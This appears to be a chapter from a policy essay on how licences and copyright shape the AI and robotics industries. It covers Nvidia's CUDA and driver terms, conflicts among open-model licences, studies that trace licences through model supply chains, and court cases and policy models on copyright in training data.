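At the end of 2017 Nvidia changed the driver licence for its GeForce and Titan gaming cards to prohibit use in data centres, except for blockchain processing (The Register, 2018). Buyers could still install the cards in a data centre, but the cards were of little use there without the driver. Nvidia said it had not built the cards for data centres. According to DatacenterDynamics, many customers suspected that it wanted them to buy its similar but more expensive Tesla cards. The blockchain exception supports their suspicion, since mining cryptocurrency also runs cards hard around the clock.

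Nvidia's February 2025 driver licence no longer contains the exception but keeps the ban. It also allows the driver to run only with Nvidia's own processors. Nvidia, as a single seller, uses these terms to charge businesses more than gamers for similar hardware. This can slow adoption by small firms and universities that would otherwise have filled a server room with gaming cards, though nobody appears to have measured how many went without the hardware.

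Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA's development tools, lets developers use the tools only to make applications for systems with Nvidia GPUs. It also prohibits reverse engineering the tools' output to translate it for another company's platform. Tom's Hardware found the translation clause in the licence installed with CUDA 11.6, and thought it was probably aimed at Chinese chipmakers and ZLUDA, a program that runs compiled CUDA applications on other chips.

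Intel and then AMD had supported ZLUDA. In 2024, at AMD's request, its developer withdrew the code AMD had funded and began rebuilding from an earlier version. The clause does not stop a company from adapting its own source code with a rival's tools. AMD offers HIP, a programming interface whose commands closely resemble CUDA's, and a tool that converts much of the code automatically. Programs written in PyTorch, a popular AI framework, can often move to another chip with few changes. Google avoided the problem by designing its own chips and software, on which it trains its Gemini models.

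In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of part of its driver, the modules that run in the core of the Linux operating system, under licences that let others modify and share it. That made it easier to maintain Linux and find faults. CUDA's main libraries and the chips' firmware (the software that runs on the chip itself) are still proprietary, so a rival cannot run CUDA programs with the published code alone.

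### What the law lets a rival copy

American copyright law gives rivals some freedom to copy an interface. When Google built its Android phone system, it copied about 11,500 lines of code from Oracle's Java so that programmers could keep using familiar commands, but it wrote its own code to carry them out. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled six to two that this was fair use. The lines were 0.4 per cent of the Java interface's 2.86 million, and Google had taken only what it needed to let programmers apply their skills to a new platform. The court did not decide whether copyright protects such interfaces.

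The ruling helps a chipmaker that copies CUDA's command names and writes its own software behind them, but it does not cancel a contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an American appeals court enforced a licence's ban on reverse engineering that copyright law might otherwise have allowed. A company that accepts Nvidia's terms therefore takes a risk if it decompiles CUDA output, which means turning the compiled program back into code an engineer can read.

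EU law is more generous. Under the Software Directive, a lawful user may decompile a program when this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it and the information needed is not readily available elsewhere. The user may decompile only the necessary parts and may not use the results to write a copy. A contract cannot take this right away. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) that the copyright in a program does not cover its functions or programming language.

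In *On reverse-engineering the KUKA Robot Language* (2010), Mühe, Angerer and other German researchers worked out how KUKA's language behaves and built software that could run programs written in it. A factory could use such software to keep its old programs when it changes controllers. It is less clear whether the directive overrides Nvidia's translation clause, because the clause concerns the output of Nvidia's tools, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

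A right to decompile does not oblige a maker to publish its interface or hand over a licence key. Competition authorities can order a maker to disclose interface information, as the European Commission did in 2004 when it required Microsoft to give rivals the information they needed to connect to Windows.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected machines access to the data they generate. A factory can request the joint temperatures and fault records available to its robots' maker, and can have the maker send them to a repair company. Connected products that enter the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed to make such data accessible. The maker may protect trade secrets, and nobody may use the data to develop a competing product. The Act helps more with maintenance than with control, because it creates no right to send commands to a robot.

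### Single owners and old machines

Nvidia already controls the rights that matter in CUDA and still refuses to license its tools for rival chips. CUDA is therefore not an anticommons, and a patent pool or another way of combining rights would change nothing. Customers need a good substitute, and the companies most able to build one are those that spend heavily on chips.

Robot arms are a less clear case, because one factory may deal with many owners. If the factory will buy the AI controller only when it can run all three makes of arm, the makers' options are complements. In the straight-line model they would cost a total of 0.75, compared with 0.50 from a single owner. But a factory with a new production line can buy all its arms from one maker, so the arms are substitutes until the factory has paid for them, and the makers have to compete for the order.

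The factory that already owns all three makes is more exposed, because replacing a working arm to avoid an expensive interface option rarely makes sense. Each maker can therefore charge more for the option than it could have before the sale, which is a separate case of hold-up by each one. The factory can limit this by including the interface options and future updates in the purchase contract for each arm.

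## Open-source and open-weight licences

A factory can copy or change KUKA's ROS driver without asking KUKA, because the driver's permissive licence gives everyone permission in advance, free of charge and on standard terms. Such a licence removes several causes of an anticommons at once. If all the owners use open licences, the total royalty is zero however many owners there are. Users don't have to find the owners or negotiate with them, and no owner can refuse them permission.

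Open licences also protect users from most hold-up, because an owner that changes its terms generally cannot withdraw the permission it gave for earlier versions. In August 2023 the software company HashiCorp stopped releasing Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, under an open-source licence. Within six weeks more than 140 companies had moved to OpenTofu, a copy based on the last open version, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026).

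All this works only if the terms fit together, and sometimes they don't.

### Copyleft licences that cannot be combined

Permissive licences rarely conflict, since they require little more than keeping a notice. A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it under the same licence. If a program combines code under two copyleft licences, each may require the whole program to be released under that licence. Nobody can then lawfully distribute the program, even though both owners charge nothing and want people to use their code.

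The file-transfer program curl ran into the problem of incompatible licences early on. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *OSI approved the curl license* that its developers switched in 1998 from the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, to the Mozilla Public License. Lawyers considered the two incompatible, which caused trouble for some users. In 2001 the developers offered the permissive MIT licence as an alternative, and a year later they dropped the Mozilla one.

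A large project cannot change its licence so easily. Thousands of people own copyright in parts of the Linux kernel, which uses the GPL, and each could object to new terms. Sun Microsystems published its ZFS file system in 2005 under a copyleft licence that is widely thought to conflict with the GPL, so Linux developers have never merged ZFS into the kernel. The kernel's divided ownership is an anticommons, though Oracle, which bought Sun, could remove much of the conflict by relicensing the ZFS code it owns. The harm has been modest, because people who want ZFS can install it separately, and the Linux distribution Ubuntu has included it since 2016 despite a dispute over whether the GPL allows that.

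AI may make copyleft conflicts easier to escape, because it makes rewriting software less work. The maintainer of Chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file is encoded, released an AI-assisted rewrite under the MIT licence instead of the old copyleft one, and some users protested. According to *The Chardet Controversy*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, saw no current basis for concluding that the rewrite had to keep the old licence, because nobody had identified copyrightable material from earlier versions in the new code. If Fontana is right, a firm with a copyleft conflict can often have an AI write a substitute.

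### Meta's terms for Llama

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, though its licence may restrict use. Some developers choose a standard software licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, and others write their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 162 types of licence on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that 12.1 per cent of the models there have licences that forbid certain harmful uses, while 61.5 per cent have ordinary open-source licences.

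Meta's licence for its Llama models is the best-known custom licence. *NVIDIA, l'OSI et la licence OpenMDW* (Misc, 2026) criticises the Llama 3 version because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need special permission, and because nobody may use Llama's output to build another model. (Meta relaxed the second rule in Llama 3.1.) The threshold is based on a company's users when Meta released the model, so a start-up that passes 700 million later doesn't have to ask. The rule lets a single owner refuse a handful of technology giants, most of them Meta's competitors, but does little to limit the number of businesses that can use Llama.

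A geographical restriction matters more for robots. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, gave companies based in the European Union no rights to the versions that can interpret images. A robot maker in Texas could therefore build on models that a German competitor had no licence to use.

Custom licences also add transaction costs, because a company's lawyers have to study each one, whereas they already know the MIT licence. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Fontana says that unfamiliar terms, restrictions and unclear drafting create legal risks that a real open-source licence does not. Red Hat has an interest in this argument because it sells open-source software, but the point is hard to dispute.

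### A robot with five sets of terms

Robot makers have a particular reason to want shared data, because text is plentiful online but somebody usually has to operate a robot to record how it should move. In October 2023 Google DeepMind and its academic partners released Open X-Embodiment, which pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories and contained more than a million recorded movements by 22 kinds of robot. In tests at five laboratories, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50 per cent more often, on average, than the methods developed for each robot separately. If the laboratories had kept their recordings to themselves or asked for payment, a collection on this scale would have been much harder to assemble.

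Suppose a start-up uses this data to build a warehouse robot. It begins with OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. The model builds on Llama 2 and was trained on Open X-Embodiment. The start-up fine-tunes OpenVLA with AgiBot World, a large collection of recordings from a Chinese humanoid maker, and adds a motion planner licensed under the GPL.

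| Component | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | CC BY 4.0 | Credit the source |
| Llama 2 | Meta's own | Pass on Meta's terms and follow its use policy |
| OpenVLA | MIT for the code | Keep the notice; Meta's terms still cover the weights |
| AgiBot World | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | No commercial use; share adaptations on the same terms |
| Motion planner | GPL version 3 | Share the whole program's source code; add no restrictions |

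OpenVLA's Hugging Face page lists the model's licence as MIT, but OpenVLA's developers warn that Meta's terms apply to the weights. A start-up that reads only the licence label will miss Meta's conditions.

Fine-tuning causes a more serious conflict, because AgiBot forbids commercial use and the start-up wants to sell robots. If the fine-tuned weights count as an adaptation of AgiBot's recordings, the start-up must also share them on AgiBot's terms and add no others. In that case the start-up cannot comply with both licences, because Meta's requires it to pass on Meta's terms as well.

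Combining the motion planner and the model into a single program creates another conflict, because the GPL does not allow restrictions like Meta's use policy. Developers can usually avoid this by running the two as separate programs that exchange messages, as ROS programs normally do.

The number of real conflicts here depends on whether a dataset's licence binds models trained on it. A Creative Commons licence, such as the two in the table, applies only where the user would otherwise need permission. If the law lets anyone train on the recordings, AgiBot's ban on commercial use does not apply to training. Meta has a stronger position because users accept its licence as a contract when they download the model.

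The start-up can also replace the parts with awkward licences. It could start with a model under Apache 2.0, record its own demonstrations and use MoveIt, a popular motion planner with a permissive licence. Recording enough demonstrations might be expensive, but none of the owners can stop the project.

### How often the terms disappear

Few developers seem to check licences this carefully. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used to fine-tune language models. More than 70 per cent had no stated licence on GitHub, a site for sharing software, or on Hugging Face. The auditors cut that share to 30 per cent by searching for the licences the datasets' creators had originally given. They also found that 66 per cent of the Hugging Face labels they analysed did not match the category of use the dataset's creator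 had chosen, and were often more permissive.

In a later study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, and traced the more popular models into 136,375 software projects. They judged that 35.5 per cent of the 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's licence terms. In 85 per cent of those cases, the model had a licence written for AI, such as Llama's, and the project had a permissive one.

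That figure depends heavily on the definition of a breach. Under the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which largely omits AI licences, only 3.2 per cent of the links were violations. The AI cases may also be less serious than they sound. The study found projects by looking for code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name, and such code often downloads the model only when somebody runs it. In those cases the project contains no copy of Llama, so its MIT licence covers only its own code, and users get the model and Meta's terms from Hugging Face.

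*Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one of the three had no stated licence. In the remaining 87,639, a permissive licence on the dataset reappeared on the application 95.1 per cent of the time. Share-alike terms, a weaker form of copyleft, reappeared in only 739 of 15,678 cases, or 4.7 per cent. Every other kind of restrictive licence reappeared less than 7 per cent of the time.

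These numbers probably reflect inattention more than deliberate removal. About 91 per cent of the project licences counted in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* were permissive, so permissive terms would appear to survive about nine times in ten even if application developers chose their licences without looking at the dataset's.

A model's licence label can omit the terms attached to its training data. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which helps software compare the meanings of sentences, has an Apache 2.0 label, and 1,656 applications in the sample use it. Jewitt and colleagues found that nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no stated licence and three have share-alike terms.

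Even properly permissive releases often omit the full licence text, which users are supposed to pass on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models with permissive labels, and found the text missing from 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models. This seems a minor risk, since an owner who labelled a model "MIT" would have trouble suing somebody for relying on that label. The risk is greater when an upstream owner never agreed to the label.

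In August 2025, the same researchers found that only 7.1 per cent of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared their training data. The two studies of complete chains therefore describe a small part of the site, and developers who disclose their data may be either more or less careful than those who don't.

### Ignored terms and careful firms

Licence terms can do little to slow a model's spread if people ignore them, and developers are behaving much like the university scientists who used patented research tools without asking. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, licences written for AI made up 19 per cent of model licences, but models with such licences accounted for at least 30 per cent of the links to software projects. Llama's popularity probably explains much of the difference.

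The legal risk remains because courts enforce open licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which concerned software for model railways, an American appeals court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright law. Jewitt and colleagues note that in 2024 a French appeals court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating the GPL.

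Small risks add up when a model has many sources. Suppose each of MiniLM's 21 datasets has a 98 per cent chance of never causing a dispute. If the risks are independent, the chance of no dispute at all is only 65 per cent. A start-up with little money may accept that risk, since a rights holder would gain little by suing it. A large manufacturer might prefer a closed model from a supplier that promises to cover copyright claims. Customers who switch from open to closed models for this reason pay more or have less control over the model.

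Nobody appears to have measured how many firms make that choice. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of 1,411 developers, of whom 26 per cent named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models and 27 per cent named the cost of computing. The survey did not ask about licences separately. Developers who had given up open models mentioned compliance about as often as those who still used them, so compliance doesn't seem to have driven people away. That comparison would miss firms whose lawyers ruled out open models from the start.

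Practitioners told Mahari and colleagues that they consider both a dataset's licence and whether other developers have already adopted it. Popularity may therefore reassure even cautious users. It is a sensible way to judge the chance of being sued, but it is poor evidence of who owns the rights.

### One licence for a whole release

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source software licences, tried to set a standard for AI with *The Open Source AI Definition*, adopted in 2024. Under the definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself can stay private if the developer cannot share it.

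Llama fails this standard because of its user threshold and use policy. Mozilla examined sixteen other notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the definition requires. A robot maker can run a model without the recipe but would need it to check whose work went into the model, which is the information most often missing from the chains described above.

The OpenMDW licence from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, has the narrower aim of simplifying permission. It covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data together. Dolan (2026) explains in *For Approval* that academic researchers had found it complicated to work out which licence to attach to each part of a release. OpenMDW grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, and leaves the model's output unrestricted. Anyone who redistributes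 the materials only has to include the licence and keep the existing notices.

On 28 May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 and announced that Nvidia would use it for future releases in four model families, including its Isaac GR00T models for robots. Models and chips are complements, so Nvidia can expect to sell more chips when robot makers get their models free.

By 31 August, OpenMDW (2026) had counted 48 groups of model releases under the licence from 12 publishers. Nvidia accounted for 30 of the groups. Even this count, which comes from the licence's own sponsors, shows that the licence depends largely on one company.

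GR00T may not have moved to OpenMDW yet. An undated list from NVIDIA shows Nemotron 3 and Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW, but GR00T under the company's older Open Model License and Apache 2.0. The announcement covered only future releases, so a robot maker needs to check the terms of the version it downloads.

The Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 to the OSI for approval in August 2026. Under one disputed clause, anyone who sues over a claim that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses the licence, unless the other side sued first. The first version applied this rule only to patents, as Apache 2.0 does. In the public review, *For Approval*, Fontana objected that a developer who sued over copying would lose the right to use the model. Misc considers the clause unfair because Nvidia was already a defendant in eight lawsuits, although Misc's manager thought it reasonable to take back a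 gift from somebody who sues. Publishers and film studios are the most likely to have a copyright claim, so the clause could deter them from using these models.

OpenMDW also cannot give users rights that the model's developer never had. It makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. A robot maker with one simple licence from Nvidia could still face a claim from someone whose videos Nvidia used for training.

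## Copyright in training data

Far more people could bring copyright claims over training data than own patents on phones or robots. Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes a blog post or takes a photograph, and it usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so nearly everything on the web belongs to someone. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, compares two collections of captioned images. A community project that accepted only public-domain images gathered 12.4 million, while LAION-5B, which draws on the whole open web, has about 5 billion.

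Hardly any of these works is worth much to a developer by itself. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it had been willing to pay $1.5 billion for all that text, the price would have been $100 per million tokens, or about $13 for a 100,000-word novel and 10 cents for a short news article. Finding the article's author and agreeing on terms would cost far more than 10 cents.

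The main obstacle is transaction costs, not royalty stacking. In Cournot's model every owner can block the product, but a language model trained without one particular novel is about as good as one trained with it, so the novelist cannot demand much. Developers built their models without asking permission. If they had needed everyone's permission first, they would probably have made deals with a few large publishers and left out the rest of the web.

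### Copying first

Developers could copy online text without the cooperation of rights holders. A website sends its pages to any program that requests them, and the nonprofit Common Crawl had been publishing copies of much of the web for years. Celera could require a contract for access to its gene data, but a newspaper cannot easily keep crawlers from copying articles that it shows to readers.

Developers also had a legal argument for training on copyrighted works without permission. American law allows "fair use" of a work without the owner's consent, and judges decide what is fair by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In 2015 an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books to build a searchable index. Since 2019, EU law has let companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner objects. It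 was unclear whether either rule covered AI training, and lawyers still disagree about it.

A developer that waited in 2020 for the courts to answer would have waited years and lost its customers to competitors that did not wait. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, but most suits by authors and newspapers came only from 2023 onwards, once ChatGPT had made the industry well known and rich. Many owners also could not tell whether a developer had used their work. Peukert counted 50 such copyright suits in the United States alone by September 2025.

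University biologists treated patented research tools in much the same way, but a large AI company, unlike most biology laboratories, is worth suing. AI developers have therefore faced copyright costs after their products went on sale.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest of these bills so far is Anthropic's, at $1.5 billion. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024. It had downloaded more than 7 million pirated books, and had also bought printed books, scanned them and kept the digital copies. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California considered each of these acts separately in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

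Alsup held that training Claude on the books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative" (Sookman, 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*). He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with more convenient digital ones and had not distributed them.

Judge Alsup ruled that storing pirated books in a permanent "central library" was not fair use. Anthropic kept the books even after deciding never to train on them again, according to the extracts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). Alsup also thought that downloading a pirated copy was unlawful even if the copy was immediately used for training and then deleted, but he did not need to decide the case on that ground.

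A trial in December 2025 would have set the damages. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) put the potential total in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled before the trial and agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). That is four times the usual legal minimum of $750.

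Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected complaints that the sum was too small. Authors and publishers had claimed their share for about 91 per cent of the books. Some copyright owners opted out and are still suing Anthropic separately.

The $3,000 was compensation for piracy, so it is a poor guide to the price of a training licence. If Alsup is right, a developer that buys a second-hand copy for a few dollars and scans it owes the author nothing. Nobody would then need permission to train on a published book, so there could be no anticommons in books.

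Other judges may disagree with Alsup. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but largely because the plaintiffs had offered weak evidence. Chhabria thought training would often be unlawful where a model's output could flood the market for the originals. Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in the Anthropic case.

The settlement also cleared rights in bulk. A class action binds every member who does not opt out, so the lawyers did not have to collect hundreds of thousands of signatures. The judge awarded the lawyers a little over $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested, according to Reuters. This is about 7 per cent of the settlement, or $210 a book. That is a reasonable cost for distributing $3,000 a book, but it would be about 16 times the value of a $13 licence.

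### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Ross asked for a licence to train it on Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

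Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers graded by how well each answered the question. The opinions were free for anyone to use, but the writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of legal points.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Ross closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the suit. Its product had therefore been off the market for five years when the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against the company on 29 September 2026.

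The court held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, explained that Ross had used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw and wanted to compete with it directly. Training an AI was only a step towards a rival product, and TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the ruling's description of the use as "minimally transformative at best". Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The argument failed because Ross had used the headnotes only to save time and could have written its questions from the ten million public opinions it already had.

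Copyright removed Ross, an AI product, from the market after some law firms had already switched to it from Westlaw. A single owner refused to license its material to a rival at any price, and the lawsuit added further expense. The owner would have refused just as firmly if it had owned every other legal text, so this was not an anticommons, and a patent pool or collecting society would have made no difference.

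The ruling's importance for language models is uncertain. Ross's system generated no text of its own, and the court "went out of its way" to say this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers still expect to test the court's reasoning in the pending suits. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) presents the rights holders' view, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

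Much will depend on what a developer builds. A company that trains a general model on millions of books looks more like Anthropic, while a robot maker that copies a competitor's annotated training videos to sell the same kind of robot looks more like Ross.

### Websites that close their doors

Many copyright owners who have not sued have tried to stop AI developers from collecting their work. A website can use a robots.txt file to specify which pages automated crawlers may visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined these files and the terms of service for 14,000 web domains that supply widely used training datasets.

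"Consent in Crisis" found that restrictions on web crawling spread rapidly between 2023 and 2024. By the end of that period, robots.txt files put about 5 per cent of all the text in C4, a large dataset of web pages, fully off limits to crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, the share was 28 per cent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4. On some sites, the terms of service contradicted the robots.txt file.

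These figures measure refusals rather than lost data, because a robots.txt file is only a request that a crawler can ignore, and copies made before a site closed still exist. But the gap between 5 and 28 per cent suggests that old text will remain easy to get while new text becomes harder to get, which favours companies that already have large collections. Site owners who block every crawler also block researchers and archives that never meant to compete with them.

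Most rights holders neither opt in to AI training nor opt out of it. In a study of the LAION images that Peukert cites, about 2 per cent had opted out and only 0.07 per cent had opted in. A developer can therefore use about 98 per cent of the works if silence means consent, but only 0.07 per cent if it means refusal. This makes the legal default far more important than the number of owners who object. Many of those who opt out are stock-photo sites, so the remaining works are also a skewed sample.

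### Can licensing scale?

Since 2023 the large developers have signed licensing deals with news agencies, publishers and websites. By September 2025 the known deals were worth at least $300 million, according to Peukert. Rights holders regard them as proof that developers can pay for what they use.

Sag (2025) disagrees, arguing in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that several of the licensing deals have little to do with training. They mainly provide reliable access to a website, or the right to retrieve current articles when a user asks about them. Reddit, for instance, sells access to posts whose copyright belongs to its users.

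Sag sees two obstacles to licensing works for training itself. First, any single work adds almost nothing, so a licence is worth negotiating only with the owner of a large collection, and few such owners exist. Second, those owners have too little text. At its normal rate of output, the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

The calculation implies that the Times publishes some 47 million tokens a year. Even a thousand equally productive publishers would take 316 years to produce enough text, though good journalism is presumably worth more per word than an average web page. Sag concludes that developers could not train the best models on licensed and public-domain material alone, but adds that this does not settle whether training is fair use.

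A company can certainly train a much smaller model without negotiating with rights holders. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size. They were two years behind the leading models, but a small company can do a great deal with such a model.

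#### The collecting societies' answer

Collecting societies have long licensed works on behalf of large numbers of small owners. A bar that plays music buys one licence from a society that represents all the songwriters, instead of asking each of them for permission. STIM, the Swedish music society, began offering a licence for AI training in September 2025. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American organisation that licenses text for publishers, has added AI uses to its licences. In a report released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office favoured letting voluntary licensing develop before the government stepped in.

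Sag doubts that collective licensing can work for language models, because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced an answer. A collecting society could not tie payments to use, so it would mostly pay the large copyright owners who already have licensing deals. Sag compares such a scheme to a tax.

The tracing problem seems less serious. European collecting societies already use surveys and rough formulas to distribute money from photocopier levies, without knowing exactly which pages people copied. Under a similar scheme for training data, authors may well find the results unfair, but a developer would still get permission in one transaction.

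More seriously, societies could bring royalty stacking back by replacing a million weak owners with several strong ones that set their prices separately. A society that represents nearly all songwriters has bargaining power that a single novelist lacks, and a model that writes, draws and composes would need separate licences for text, pictures and music. In 2024 the German music society GEMA proposed that providers pay 30 per cent of their net income from generating music. That figure is only an opening demand, as the phone patent owners' announced rates were, but if three societies each asked for 30 per cent of the same income, the total would be 90 per cent.

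### Who can afford to pay

Some critics of licensing worry that only the largest developers could pay for it. The biggest deals are for fixed sums. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google's with Reddit about $60 million a year. If the licences needed to compete cost $300 million a year, a developer with sales of $10 billion would spend 3 per cent of its sales on them, while one with sales of $100 million could not afford them.

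Like fixed patent fees, such costs protect large developers from new competitors. A percentage royalty would be easier on small firms, but it would not suit a developer that gives its model away and has no sales revenue to share.

Rights holders can fairly reply that data is a small part of the budget for a company that trains frontier models. Peukert cites research that attributes 29 to 49 per cent of the development costs of several such models to staff and the rest to computing. A developer that can pay for both can probably pay for books too. This argument is weaker for a start-up that adapts an existing open-weight model for a few thousand dollars.

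Lawsuits have the same uneven effect. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and stayed in business, while Ross closed before any court had decided whether it was liable. Existing developers would also gain if courts began to require licences now, because they have already trained models on text that newcomers would have to license. No one seems to have measured how many developers have stayed out of the market because of licence costs.

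### Peukert's four options

If neither free copying nor private bargaining is satisfactory, the law could give everyone permission to copy at a set price, which is called a statutory licence. Peukert uses an economic model to compare this licence with three alternatives and estimate the total yearly benefit of each. The total is the gains to users, AI companies and creators, minus the costs of administration and of making new works.

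| Option | Works available for training | Payment | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Rate set by an authority | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated | $84.6 billion |
| Exception | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | Those whose owners do not object | None | $73.9 billion |

In the model, AI is more valuable when it can learn from a larger share of existing works and when new works keep arriving. A copyright exception makes all works available but doesn't pay creators, so they produce less and the training data becomes outdated. An opt-out also removes some of the data. A licensing market pays creators but is expensive. The statutory licence keeps all works available and raises just enough money to restore the flow of new ones.

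Creators would gain only $3 million in total from it, because their royalties of about $2.2 billion would do little more than cover the cost of the extra works. In the licensing market they would gain $32.2 billion, nearly all of it at users' expense, which may explain why owners prefer to negotiate.

Peukert warns that the figures are illustrations and not policy advice. The warning is justified, because most of the differences come from a few assumptions.

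#### How much less people would create

The gap between the statutory licence and the exception comes from an assumed 21 per cent fall in new works. This figure is from Unsplash, a photography website where photographers uploaded fewer pictures after the site released their images for commercial AI research. Other studies of stock-photo sites found similar declines. But Unsplash photographers had been giving their pictures away, so it is hard to say how novelists or journalists would react, or whether a small royalty would bring the photographers back.

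The result is very sensitive to how far the flow of new works falls. In the model, the value of AI varies with the square root of that flow, and the total benefit varies with the square of the value of AI. A 21 per cent fall in new works therefore cuts the total benefit by 21 per cent, from about $101.5 billion to $79.8 billion. A 5 per cent fall would cut it by about $5 billion. If new works did not fall at all, a royalty would have nothing to restore, and the exception would be at least as good as a statutory licence.

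#### What a licensing market would charge

Peukert writes that identifying owners across the web is "close to impossible" and cites an estimate that clearing rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning the works. In the data, however, these costs account for only a small part of the licensing market's poor performance.

The model sets the cost of administration at 10 per cent of royalties in both the licensing market and the statutory scheme. This is the average for 19 collecting societies, mostly large ones in western Europe. The model also accounts for the effort owners must make to join, but its formula is generous, since a royalty of just 3 per cent of sales would bring 99 per cent of works into the market. The model therefore assumes away most of the difficulty that worries Sag.

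The licensing market does worse in the model mainly because its prices are so high. Administration costs $3.8 billion a year, which implies royalties of about $38 billion, while AI companies keep $1.3 billion. Copyright owners therefore take 97 per cent of sales. When Peukert wrote, real licensing deals were worth at least $300 million in total, and $300 million is less than a hundredth of the yearly royalties in the model. Predictions of smartphone royalties were also too high. A real licensing market would probably charge less than the model assumes and cover far fewer works.

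#### The value of the last few works

The opt-out ranks last because missing works are extremely harmful in the model. The value of AI falls by nearly 6 per cent if owners withdraw 2 per cent of works, and by 86 per cent if they withdraw half. These figures are hard to believe because Peukert also reviews evidence that each addition of data improves AI less than the one before. The model would be right only if the withdrawn works were quite unlike the others, as some scientific journals or newspapers in less widely spoken languages might be.

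#### A modest royalty

The statutory royalty takes about half of what users pay for AI, compared with 3.4 per cent for smartphones. Administration costs of $243 million imply royalties of about $2.4 billion, and AI companies keep $2.3 billion. In the model, the price of AI nearly doubles but use falls by only about 1 per cent, because the American survey behind the model found that people valued AI at $97 billion a year and it had cost them only a few billion. AI companies' sales have grown several-fold since then, so $2.4 billion in royalties would now be a much smaller percentage of what users pay.

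A statutory licence removes the need to find copyright owners before training and takes away their power to refuse, which no private market can do. The case for it does not depend on these numbers. The licence is worth having if payment leads to more new works and most of the money reaches the people who make them.

### Collective and statutory licences in law

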